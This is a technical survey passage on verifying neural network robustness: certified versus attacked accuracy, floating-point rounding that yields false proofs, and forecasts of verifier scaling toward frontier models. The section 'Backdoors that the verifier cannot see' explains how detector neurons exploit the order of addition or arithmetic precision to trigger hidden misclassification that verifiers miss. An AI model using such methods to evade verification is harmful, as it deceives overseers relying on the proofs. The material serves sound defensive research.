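According to Bunzel, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at a radius of 8/255 has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and an accuracy under attack of 75.28%. RobustBench's newest entry dates from 2024, so stronger models may exist. The highest certified accuracy in De Palma's comparison at this radius is 40.39%, achieved by SortNet, a network whose architecture limits its Lipschitz constant. The gap between these two models is therefore 34.9 points. It widens to 39.8 points against the best ReLU network, which has a certified accuracy of 35.52%.

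We can use De Palma's networks to break those 39.8 points into parts. The networks all use CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network that is standard in this field. Based on the layer sizes that Kaulen and colleagues list, it has about 17 million parameters on CIFAR-10.

| Network and measurement at 8/255 | Accuracy | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Leading RobustBench model, attacked | 75.28% | |
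| Adversarially trained CNN-7, attacked | 41.62% | 33.7 |
| CNN-7 trained with CC-Dist, attacked | 36.80% | 4.8 |
| The same CC-Dist network, certified | 35.52% | 1.3 |

A better verifier could recover only the last 1.3 points. CNN-7 loses the 4.8 points of accuracy under attack when training must also make its robustness provable. The largest part, 33.7 points, separates CNN-7 from a much deeper network and may also reflect differences in training data and method. The cross-model gap is a poor measure of verifiers, but it gives an idea of how much robustness a developer would give up today to get proofs.

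The cross-model gap at 2/255 has to be estimated because RobustBench does not rank CIFAR-10 models at that radius. Any change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the leading model's attack accuracy at 2/255 should lie between its 8/255 accuracy of 75.28% and its standard accuracy of 93.6%. The best certified accuracy in De Palma's comparison is 64.60%, so the cross-model gap should be between about 11 and 29 points, compared with about six points within the same network.

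For ImageNet, these results can't be meaningfully subtracted. The leading RobustBench model has a standard accuracy of 78.80% and an attack accuracy of 62.12% at 4/255. The closest certified results are for ImageNet64 at 1/255, where De Palma's networks average 14.12%. The 48-point difference compares two radii, two image sizes and two very different networks. Because the certified figure is for the smaller radius, the difference also understates how far apart the methods are.

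### Problems in how certified training is evaluated

The certified figures are uncertain. Every certified training method has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, and papers usually report one setting. One method can therefore look better than another because its developers chose a different balance or tuned it more.

Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's whole Pareto front, the settings at which neither standard nor certified accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They trained 300 networks per method on each benchmark, used incomplete verification to pick candidates and then ran complete verification on the best ones. On TinyImageNet, this search raised MTL-IBP from a published 35.97% standard and 27.73% certified accuracy to 39.75% and 30.67%. Tuning thus gave this older method higher certified accuracy than the newer CC-Dist network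 in De Palma's comparison (27.88%), although the CC-Dist network has higher standard accuracy (43.78%).

Better tuning did not help much at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In the group's comparison, the best settings for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP gave certified accuracies of 35.35%, 34.96% and 35.27%. IBP had already reached 34.97% in 2021, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. SortNet's 40.39% suggests that the plateau is specific to ReLU networks trained with IBP.

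Researchers also commonly tune on the test set, the same images on which they report results. De Palma did this, as did Kaulen and colleagues in their main experiments, to keep their results comparable with earlier work. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, their fronts were worse at 2/255 for every method, and almost always worse at 8/255. Published certified accuracies are therefore probably too high for new images. Retraining the same configuration with different random seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, and many claimed advances are no larger than that.

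### The effect of radius

On a fixed network, the gap first grows with the radius and then shrinks. At radius zero, attack accuracy and certified accuracy both equal standard accuracy. At a very large radius, the attack breaks nearly every input, so few inputs remain to certify and the gap is again close to zero. A small gap can therefore mean either that the verifier is tight or that the network is hardly robust.

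The gap can be no larger than the accuracy under attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 had AutoAttack accuracy of 46.95% at radius 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. At the largest radius, a verifier that proved nothing would leave a gap of only 11.48 points. A classifier that gave every image the same label would do almost as well, with 10% attacked and certified accuracy at every radius and therefore no gap.

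For networks trained with CC-Dist, the gap is 6.2 points at 2/255 and 1.4 points at 8/255. The share of unbroken images that remain undecided also falls, from 8.8% to 3.7%. This does not show that proofs become easier as the radius grows, because a different network was trained for each radius and the IBP weight was 50 times larger at 8/255.

### The effect of width and depth

Evidence on network size is thin. Kaulen and colleagues trained narrower, wider, shallower and deeper variants of CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Doubling the number of filters gave strong results across the range of trade-offs, in line with earlier findings. The combined front also included some standard CNN-7 networks, as well as five-layer networks trained with MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and warn that its limit of 300 seconds per image may favour small networks.

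These results give certified accuracy but not the gap at each size, and they cover a narrow range of sizes. Based on the listed layer sizes, the five-layer network has about 4 million parameters, the narrow CNN-7 about 8.5 million and the wide one about 35 million. The largest is less than ten times the size of the smallest, and a billion-parameter network is almost 30 times larger than the largest. The gap is wider on GPT-2 medium than on GPT-2 small, as described earlier, but two models with incomplete error bounds are not enough to fit a curve.

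Accuracy under attack has a clearer trend. The best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 has risen from 65.87% in late 2020 to 75.28% now. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) describes how 50 million additional images sustained records on CIFAR-10 and larger models gave strong results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy for ReLU networks changed by less than one percentage point between 2021 and 2026. If both trends continue, the cross-model gap will widen, though the gap on any single network may not. Lipschitz networks certified in the ℓ2 norm need a separate forecast because their proofs do not depend on branch and bound.

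The same-network gap stops being informative for large models once their certified accuracy reaches zero, because it then equals attack accuracy and contains no information about the verifier. The adversarially trained CNN-7 for 8/255, with 17 million parameters, already had a certified accuracy of 0.0%, so a billion-parameter network could not score lower, however much harder it was to verify.

Varying the radius instead of fixing it would avoid this floor. For each network size, an experimenter would find the largest radius at which the verifier certifies half of the images that the attack cannot break, using the same training method and time limit throughout. If that radius declined steadily over several powers of ten in network size, the trend would support an extrapolation. None of the studies here report such a series, and the gaps they report give no reliable slope to extend to a billion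 parameters.

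## Rounding errors and false proofs

The certified accuracies above count an image whenever a verifier returned "proved". Most verifiers model the network as computing with real numbers, but a deployed network has limited precision and rounds after almost every operation, so it is a slightly different function. A proof about the real-number network can therefore fail for the deployed one, and the guaranteed bounds on the difference between their outputs grow with width and depth.

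### Precision and the order of addition

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ it can represent only even integers. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while computing 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1.

A GPU splits long sums among parallel units, and the order in which it combines the partial sums can change with the library, the hardware and the batch size. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a protocol for checking neural network computations, identifies two more sources of variation, the scheduler and software that fuses several operations into one.

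Low-precision weights cause a separate problem. Developers often store a large model's weights in 16 or 8 bits to save memory, and this rounding changes the model's function before it processes any input. A verifier can load the rounded weights, but a proof about the original weights does not carry over to them.

Rounding can break even a property that is obvious from a function's formula. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in real arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003.

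### Backdoors that the verifier cannot see

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretically sound verifiers, which correctly bound the network's output in real-number arithmetic, from practically sound ones, which bound every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that interval bounds, even with careful rounding, can miss a possible output if the deployed network may add its terms in a different order from the verifier. Interval bounds are practically sound if the order is fixed and the verifier follows it with the same precision and rounding rules.

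To exploit the difference, they built "detector" neurons. One of these neurons adds 512 ones, then a number ω, then −ω. ω is the point at which adding 1 to a number no longer changes it. In the listed order, the result is 512. If ω comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The attacker wires the detector into a classifier so that 0 switches on a backdoor that changes the predictions. A second design computes ω + 1 − ω to detect the precision of the arithmetic.

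The host network was a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers. With the precision backdoor, its accuracy was 98.11% in one format and 0.11% in the other. With one order-based backdoor, accuracy depended on batch size. In PyTorch on a GPU, it was 0.11% when the network processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations, including β-CROWN, on 100 images per network. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of these images. All ten configurations missed the precision backdoor and the order-based backdoor that was hardest to detect, six missed an intermediate one, and none missed the easiest. The hardest order-based backdoor was never triggered in the eight environments they tested, although the rules of floating-point arithmetic permit the order of operations that triggers it.

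An attacker had to choose these networks' weights. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether ordinary networks have the same problem, using a formally verified certifier. The certifier uses exact fractions and a Lipschitz constant but assumes that the network does not round. On three normally trained 32-bit image classifiers, false certificates existed only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, a search over ordinary images with 8-bit pixels found no false certificates.

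Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect at the output. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced at least 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

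### How the error grows

A neuron with n inputs adds n products. Each product picks up one rounding when the computer forms it and at most n − 1 more during the additions. If a single rounding changes a result by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, the standard bound is

|computed sum − true sum| ≤ γₙ · Σⱼ|wⱼxⱼ|, with γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

The bound holds for any order of addition, as long as no number becomes too large or too close to zero for the format. For n = 4,096, it gives the following values.

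| Format | u | γₙ |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00024 |
| 16-bit (float16) | 0.00049 | 6.4 |
| 16-bit (BFloat16) | 0.0039 | 8.6 million |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most 0.024% of the sum of the products' absolute values. If the products have random signs, they largely cancel, and the true sum is typically about a fiftieth of that total, so the error bound is about 1.2% of the true sum.

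In float16, the bound allows an error more than six times the sum of the absolute values, so it gives no information. The actual error can also be large. Adding 4,096 ones one at a time in float16 gives 2,048, because 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding them in pairs gives the correct 4,096. Some accelerators avoid this by adding 16-bit products in a 32-bit register, which brings the error much closer to the 32-bit figure.

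Later layers magnify the errors of earlier ones and add their own. Let D be the limit on the distance between the computed and true vectors, and r a limit on the length of the true vector. Leaving out biases and numbers near zero, Murray's recurrence is

Dₗ = (a + κb) · Dₗ₋₁ + κb · rₗ₋₁.

Here a is the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can lengthen a vector, b is the same factor for the matrix of the weights' absolute values, and κ is γₙ plus a small term for one more rounding.

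For ReLU layers of 4,096 neurons with random weights scaled so that a = 1, b is about 25.5, and κb is about 0.0062 in 32-bit arithmetic. The limit on the error is 0.6% of r after one layer, 22% after 32 and 86% after 100. Doubling the weights leaves these percentages unchanged but makes r double at every layer, so r grows by a factor of about 4 billion over 32 layers. In float16, the limit after one layer is about 160 times the length of the vector.

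Like interval bounds, these limits grow much faster than the actual rounding errors, because those errors partly cancel. A sound proof has to use these limits unless it can establish tighter ones.

### Proofs that include rounding

A verifier can avoid these false proofs by requiring a larger margin. If rounding can move the margin by at most E anywhere in the input region, a verifier that proves f(x) > E in real arithmetic also proves that the deployed margin stays positive. Murray's certifier starts from the margin that the deployed network computes at the original input, so it subtracts two error terms, one for that input and one for the worst point in the region. It can tighten both by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the size of the activations and errors.

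The table gives the certified accuracy on each test set.

| Network | Real arithmetic | 32-bit, worst-case limits | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| HIGGS-1024 (particle physics) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to its inputs, which are long vectors compared with the radius. A network with the same architecture that classifies handwritten characters lost less than one percentage point.

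The loss in certified inputs also rose with width. When Murray widened five-layer networks on the particle-physics task from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the loss under worst-case limits rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, or about 2.4 times per doubling. Three more doublings at that rate would eliminate all of the roughly 82.5% of inputs that the certifier approves in real arithmetic. The projection is crude, and the loss was at most 1.4 points when measurements replaced the worst-case limits. Still, the projection shows why a small rounding loss on a small network is weak evidence about the loss on a large one.

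The widest of these networks has about 4.2 million weights, judging by its layer sizes. Certification took milliseconds per input on a laptop, but in float16 the certifier approved nothing on any network. The theory also excludes activations whose computation introduces rounding error, such as sigmoid and tanh, so it does not yet cover the smooth activations in many language models.

Bound propagation loses more to rounding because it must allow for error in every operation of its own analysis. GPUPoly, the verifier for large image classifiers described earlier, certified 41.26% of the CIFAR-10 images in real arithmetic. It certified 3.00% with Murray's deliberately lenient accounting for 32-bit rounding, and 0.02% with GPUPoly's own 32-bit mode. Murray's networks were trained in a way that suits Lipschitz certificates, so GPUPoly might lose less on other networks.

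Another approach is to verify the code that implements a network instead of the mathematical network. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 verification problems in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

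### Counterexamples that depend on the hardware

Rounding also affects counterexamples. In the 2025 VNN-COMP, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on the machine that ran the verifier but not when the organisers replayed them on different hardware. A margin of −3 × 10⁻⁸ on one machine can be 10⁻⁸ on another. The organisers had not seen this in earlier contests, so they scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

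| Tool | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, 10⁻⁶ tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

The total number of errors rose eightfold. The number of proofs credited to each tool fell by exactly as much as its errors rose, so all 433 new errors were "proved" verdicts that a newly accepted counterexample contradicted. SobolBox accounts for 382 of them. α,β-CROWN had no errors under either rule. The tolerance also moved nnenum ahead of NNV in the ranking.

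Many of those 433 proofs may be correct. A tolerance changes the property being checked, so an output of 5 × 10⁻⁷ counts as a violation even though it is greater than zero. Ladner and colleagues point out that two tools can therefore give opposite verdicts that are both right, one about the original property and one about the relaxed version.

The 2026 contest therefore allowed no tolerance on inputs and replayed every counterexample with one fixed version of the reference software. A counterexample that failed by 10⁻⁴ or less at the output still earned full points but could not count against another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that the replay also introduces rounding errors, so the answer in borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

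### Planted counterexamples

Verifiers can also be wrong because of ordinary programming errors. These are hard to notice on difficult instances, where no tool finds a counterexample that would contradict a false proof. In the 2023 contest, the verifier Marabou reported proving every instance of a vision transformer benchmark. The organisers later traced this result to a problem in its use of an external solver.

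In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with known counterexamples. For each chosen image, they picked a random change within the radius and trained the network to misclassify the changed image by a small margin, since a large margin would make the counterexample easier to find. At the same time, they used adversarial training to make the network resist attacks everywhere else in the region. They then discarded every instance in which a stronger attack found a counterexample or the network still classified the changed image correctly.

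The benchmark contains 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples and covers fully connected, convolutional and transformer designs. A verifier that returns "proved" on any of these instances has a bug. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, so winning the annual contest does not show that a verifier is sound.

The original benchmark also contains ordinary instances, so that developers cannot assume every instance has a counterexample. In the 2025 contest version, every instance has one, and developers can learn this from its description, so a tool could pass by never returning "proved" on that benchmark. Passing also gives no evidence about bugs that appear only in larger networks, such as errors in code that splits matrices across GPUs.

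### What to demand of a claimed proof

A claimed proof about a large model should state which arithmetic it covers: the number formats of the weights and sums, the orders of addition it allows, and how it treats fused operations. If it covers only real arithmetic, the proved margin should exceed a guaranteed bound on rounding error over the whole input region. Testing a few inputs does not establish that bound, just as sampling did not justify the safety multiplier in the GPT-2 certificates.

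Someone other than the verifier's developers should be able to check the proof with a separate program. For branch and bound, the proof would list the cases and the slopes and multipliers for each. The checker can skip the search and the tuning, because any permitted slopes and multipliers give a valid bound. It still has to recompute the bounds on the hidden neurons, which takes about 10²² operations for the 7-billion-parameter example. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing tools each work with only one verifier. The contest's organisers describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

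The checker must also control its own rounding. Exact fractions are safe but slow. An earlier certifier that used them took tens of hours to bound the weight matrix of the input layer in one CIFAR-10 network. Murray used 64-bit arithmetic with tracked errors and got nearly identical results for the whole network in 19.5 seconds.

Reviewers also need to read the theorem, because a proof checker cannot check whether the theorem describes the deployed system. Murray developed the formal proofs with generative AI in Rocq, a program that checks each logical step, and audited the definitions, assumptions and main statements by hand. The checked proof covers only one order of addition, while the textbook bound covers every order. It also does not cover the Python program that issues the certificates.

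Finally, the developer should run the model with the hardware, software and batch sizes it will use to serve users, and compare the outputs with the claimed bounds. This test can refute the proof for that system with a single output outside the bounds, but it cannot confirm the proof, however many inputs pass. *TAO* can check such runs without requiring identical bits, by accepting each operation's result if it falls within a tolerance. Some of its tolerances come from percentiles of measured errors, which do not guarantee a limit on the error.

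## Orders of magnitude between verifiers and frontier models

People often state the gap between verifiers and frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The size of the gap depends on which network the verifier has handled, what it proved about that network, and whether one counts parameters, operations, memory or inputs.

### A target with a published size

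OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the parameter counts of their leading models, so the calculation here uses a model whose developer does. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), a page dated 5 November, lists 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active ones, plus a vision encoder of 1.6 billion. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Active parameters are those used to process one token.

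The exact figures matter little on a logarithmic scale. In *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor*, Gerke gave 49 billion active parameters for the preview version, which changes the result by 0.03 powers of ten. The choice of model matters more. Gerke notes that models from OpenAI and Anthropic outperform Large 4 on software tasks, and if one of them has ten times as many parameters, every parameter gap below grows by one power of ten.

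If the router provably makes the same choices for every permitted input, a proof has to cover only 52 billion parameters per token. Otherwise it must also cover every expert that some permitted input could select, which moves the count towards the full 1.05 trillion.

### The ratio for each baseline

The gaps in this table are powers of ten, so 3.9 means a factor of about 8,000.

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier established | Gap to 1.05 trillion | Gap to 52 billion |
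|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest LipNeXt image classifier | 2 billion | Labels stay the same within an ℓ2 radius | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 17 of 18 robustness properties | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Next token stays the same, using sampled error estimates | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Contest vision transformers | up to 76,000 | 125 of 200 robustness properties | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Drone controller | 275 | 68 of 80 stability properties | 9.6 | 8.3 |

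The smallest gap, 2.7 orders of magnitude, is for a network designed to be certifiable. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers with one to two billion parameters whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance. If a two-class network outputs f(x) and its Lipschitz constant is at most K, no input change shorter than |f(x)|/K can alter the answer, so one run of the network yields the certificate. The design omits attention, which lacks a simple Lipschitz bound. The gap therefore measures how far this kind of network would have to grow and doesn't indicate when anyone could verify an existing language model.

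The VGGNet16 result covers an ordinary network from 2014. Its 18 properties let anything from one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values vary. α,β-CROWN proved 17 of them and found a counterexample to the other. The baseline depends on the tool as well as the network. In the contest results of Kaulen and colleagues, nnenum proved 14 of the properties, PyRAT 13 and NNV none.

The whole-model certificates for GPT-2 small rely on sampling, so they are not proofs, although the model's size makes it look equally close to frontier models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* gives closed-form bounds only for attention in the first layer. One first-layer head's attention scores depend on two weight matrices of 768 × 64 entries each, about 98,000 weights in total, plus a normalisation step. Counting only those weights, the gap is 7.0 orders of magnitude, about the same as for the contest's vision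 transformers.

Even within one layer, size does not determine what a verifier can prove. The researchers tested two heads in GPT-2's first layer that have the same number of weights and that earlier work had credited with spotting a repeated name. At ε = 0.0005, the method certified that one head's main attention target stays the same on all 60 prompts, but it could certify this for the other head on only one prompt.

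Of the contest networks, the vision transformers are the most similar to a language model, but one has only two layers and the other three. Both have three attention heads, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with a version that is easier to bound. The 125 proofs, out of 200 instances, were at ε = 1/255 with a limit of 100 seconds. The designers chose those instances after removing images that an attack could break and images that a CROWN-like method could easily prove, so the 62.5% success rate does not apply to ordinary images.

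The 275-parameter controller is the furthest in size from frontier models, and its property is one of the harder ones to verify. The verifier had to show that the controller steers a simulated drone towards a stable state from everywhere in a ring-shaped region, not just near one test input. Such properties can require very large search trees, as the earlier subproblem counts for lsnc show. A larger gap in parameters can reflect a harder property rather than a weaker verifier.

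### Computation, memory, inputs and depth

The next table compares the dense trillion-parameter model from the runtime estimate with the largest cases in the studies and contests described so far. If the model passes one value between layers for every four hidden neurons, each of its 10,000 prompt tokens contributes 16,384 varying inputs.

| Measure | Largest case | Trillion-parameter model | Gap |
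|---|---|---|---|
| Operations for one property | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 7.2 |
| Memory for one coefficient matrix | 24 GB | 107 PB | 6.7 |
| Input numbers that vary | 150,528 | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 3.0 |
| Layers | 21 | 100 | 0.7 |

The first figure comes from the longest run that finished, which took 78,818 seconds on the Quadrotor-2D benchmark. It assumes a generous 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the real gap is probably larger. The 24 GB is the memory of the largest GPU that contestants could choose in 2025. Slicing the matrix closes most of the memory gap but requires more computation.

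The contest included one network with more inputs, a 1.8-million-parameter model with 1.2 million varying inputs. The tools found six counterexamples on it and no proofs. The gap would widen with a million-token prompt, the longest that Large 4 accepts. That prompt is 100 times as long as the assumed one, and the work grows with the square of the length, so the total would exceed 10³¹ operations.

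Depth has the smallest gap, with 21 layers in the larger cifar100 network and 100 in a frontier model. But interval bounds can loosen by a constant factor at every layer, so their looseness can grow exponentially with depth, and the ratio of layer counts understates the effect of this gap.

Gerke reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs. Assuming each GPU sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second for 100 days, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Bounding the neurons for one prompt in the dense model would take 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, about 40 times as many.

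If routing is fixed, counting only active parameters reduces the computation per pass by a factor of 19 and lowers the total to about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, or twice the assumed training run. A larger developer might use 5 × 10²⁶ operations for training, in which case the dense estimate is 2.6 times the training run and the sparse one about a seventh of it. Under any of these assumptions, verifying one prompt takes an amount of computation broadly comparable to training a model.

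At Mistral's price of $0.70 per million input tokens, running a 10,000-token prompt costs 0.7 cents. The 6.6 × 10¹⁰ backward passes would cost about $460 million if each were priced like an ordinary run. Interval bounds need only a few passes and would cost a few cents, but they would almost certainly prove nothing on a model this deep.

### Which constraint binds first

A constraint binds first if it stops proofs at a smaller network size than the others. Tightness and computation are hard to separate because branch and bound uses extra computation to tighten the bounds, though inefficiently. Tightness can reasonably be said to bind first when the initial bounds are feasible to compute but so loose that no realistic amount of splitting could complete the proof.

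GPT-2 small meets most of that description. In the second-layer attention tests described earlier, CROWN had enough time and memory to finish but certified almost nothing. A thousand accelerators could complete the bounding work estimated earlier for a 7-billion-parameter model in about two hours, which a large developer could afford today. So for pretrained transformers, the bounds already fail at 124 million parameters, while computing them becomes too expensive only somewhere above 7 billion.

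This conclusion depends on the radius ε. Every reasonable bound becomes tight as ε approaches zero, so at a small enough radius computation would become the limit before looseness does. But the radii tested on GPT-2 are probably already too small to cover replacing a single word, and a larger radius would loosen the bounds further.

Both constraints tighten on GPT-2 medium. It has 2.9 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and certifying second-layer attention took about 2,700 seconds per sample instead of 22. Even at half the radius (ε = 0.0005), the new method certified 41.1% of cases, while 90.9% survived the attack. A power law fitted to the two runtimes has an exponent of 4.6 and predicts about 2 × 10¹⁹ seconds per sample at 1.05 trillion parameters. An exponent of 2 predicts about 750 years. Neither forecast is reliable, because there are only two runtimes and they were measured at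 different radii, but both would be impractical for a developer.

VGGNet16 and LipNeXt are counterexamples to any general claim that bounds stop being tight by 100 million parameters. LipNeXt's bound is tight by design and takes little compute at two billion parameters. The claim holds for networks not trained to be provable, when every input may vary by a useful amount. To refute it for those networks, an experimenter would need a family of pretrained transformers on which full CROWN bounds verify most of the inputs that attacks fail to break, at every size until the runs take too much compute. None of the studies described here found such a family.

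### A forecast in years

If the largest network that verifiers can solve grows by v powers of ten per year, the target grows by w, and the present gap is G, then the gap closes in

G / (v − w) years.

The longest record for v starts in 2017, when Katz and colleagues verified the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters. By 2025, the largest network solved in the contest had 138 million. That is an increase of 4.0 orders of magnitude in eight years, or 0.5 per year.

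The average may hide a plateau. The VGGNet16 benchmark dates from 2022, and the contest used it again in 2026. If the tools of 2022 could already solve one of its properties, v was 0.8 per year until 2022 and has been zero since.

Mistral's models give one estimate of w. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters for Large 3, which was released eleven months before the Large 4 page. Total parameters grew by 0.21 orders of magnitude per year and active parameters by 0.11. The table uses the total count and shows the years until verifiers reach it.

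| Baseline | Fixed target, v = 0.8 | Fixed target, v = 0.5 | Growing target, v = 0.8 | Growing target, v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 3 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| Vision transformers | 9 | 14 | 12 | 24 |
| Drone controller | 12 | 19 | 16 | 32 |

The estimates in the table range from 3 to 32 years, and including slower progress would widen the range. At v = 0.25, the VGGNet16 row with a growing target gives about 90 years, because the target grows almost as fast as the verifiers. At v = 0, the gap never closes. If progress is measured in operations instead, a gap of 7.2 powers of ten is 24 doublings, which would take 48 years if the computation available for one property doubled every two years.

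These dates estimate, at most, the year in which verifiers will solve some property of some network of that size if past growth continues, not when a verifier will prove something useful about a frontier model. The bottom two rows also use a growth rate from other kinds of network. The contest has used the same two vision transformers since 2023, so there is no growth in size to measure for that kind of network.

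### Assumptions that can break the forecast

A new method can produce faster growth than the trend predicts. According to Hu and colleagues, most earlier Lipschitz-based systems had at most 32 million parameters. An increase from 32 million to two billion is 1.8 powers of ten, which would take three and a half years at v = 0.5. However, the jump came with a new architecture, so developers of existing models did not benefit. Forecasters should state whether they count such jumps and, if so, whether the jumps apply to the target.

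The plateau since 2022 may reflect the contest's rules and the benchmark proposers' choices as much as the verifiers' capabilities. Proposers choose the networks, and the current cifar100 benchmark keeps only two of the four models in its 2022 version. The contest also limits each benchmark to six hours in total. At 1,200 seconds per instance, the limit for VGGNet16 in 2026, 18 instances use up all six hours. A proposer who submits a much larger network must accept fewer instances or less time for each.

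The growth of frontier models is just as uncertain. Two models from one company give a poor estimate of w, and developers could shrink their models or make them much larger. The forecast is most sensitive to w when w is close to v.

Mixture-of-experts routing can also make parameter count a poor guide to verification difficulty. Suppose a router scores two experts at 0.500 and 0.499 for the last slot it fills. A tiny change in the input can reverse their order, and the layer's output then jumps as one expert's result replaces the other's. The model has no finite Lipschitz constant over a region containing such a jump, so a LipNeXt-style certificate would fail there.

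A mixture-of-experts model with 100 layers makes about a million routing decisions on a 10,000-token prompt. If the input region leaves one in a thousand of these undecided between two experts, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The verifier can avoid listing them by computing one bound that covers both experts at each undecided decision, but that bound is looser, and the looseness passes to every later layer. A dense model with 52 billion parameters makes no routing decisions, so it may be much easier to verify than a sparse model with 52 billion active parameters.

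### Checking a published gap

The claim that verifiers are three orders of magnitude short of frontier models compares a billion parameters with a trillion. The arithmetic is correct, but whether the comparison is meaningful depends on which network has the billion parameters. If it's a LipNeXt classifier, the gap is between a specially designed image classifier and a language model, and the claim needs an argument that the method transfers. If it's GPT-2, it matters whether any quantity in the certificate was sampled.

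A useful statement of the property being verified gives the norm, the radius, the number of inputs that vary, the share of instances proved and any filtering done beforehand. The largest network in TLLVerifyBench has 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so it is a weak baseline for a model whose property lets 160 million inputs vary.

Proof counts also depend on what the source accepts as a proof. On cifar100 in 2025, the contest credited NNV with 190 proofs out of 200 instances and α,β-CROWN with 100. But α,β-CROWN also found counterexamples on 29 instances, so at least 19 had both a credited proof and a counterexample. NNV's developers state that one of its methods, which they use because it handles large networks better, provides only probabilistic guarantees. Taking the largest count in the results table as the state of the art would therefore overestimate what verifiers can prove.

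A parameter comparison should state whether the target model's size is published or guessed, and whether it counts total or active parameters. For Large 4, the choice between total and active parameters alone changes the gap by 1.3 powers of ten. The comparison should also be made in operations, estimated as the number of neurons to bound times the number of operations in one pass. Here the gap in operations is several powers of ten larger than the parameter gap, so comparing parameters alone makes the problem look easier than it is.

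A claim that includes a date should also be tested with a different solved network as the baseline and with the growth rate from a different period. In the table above, switching the baseline from VGGNet16 to the vision transformers nearly doubles every entry, and using only the growth rate since 2022 gives no date at all. When a forecast varies this much, the author should publish the range.

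## Networks designed to be certified at a billion parameters

Hu and colleagues fixed a bound and then trained LipNeXt, the image classifier with the smallest gap to frontier models in the comparison above, to satisfy it. A verifier instead searches for a bound after the network has been trained.

### A certificate from one run

The bound is a Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, so moving the input by a distance δ moves the vector of class scores by at most Lδ. The top class's lead over a rival shrinks fastest when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount, so it can shrink by at most √2 · Lδ. The certified radius, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, state it, is therefore

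radius = (top score − best rival score) / (√2 · L).

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the radius is 0.35. As in the two-class case, one run of the network is enough to compute it.

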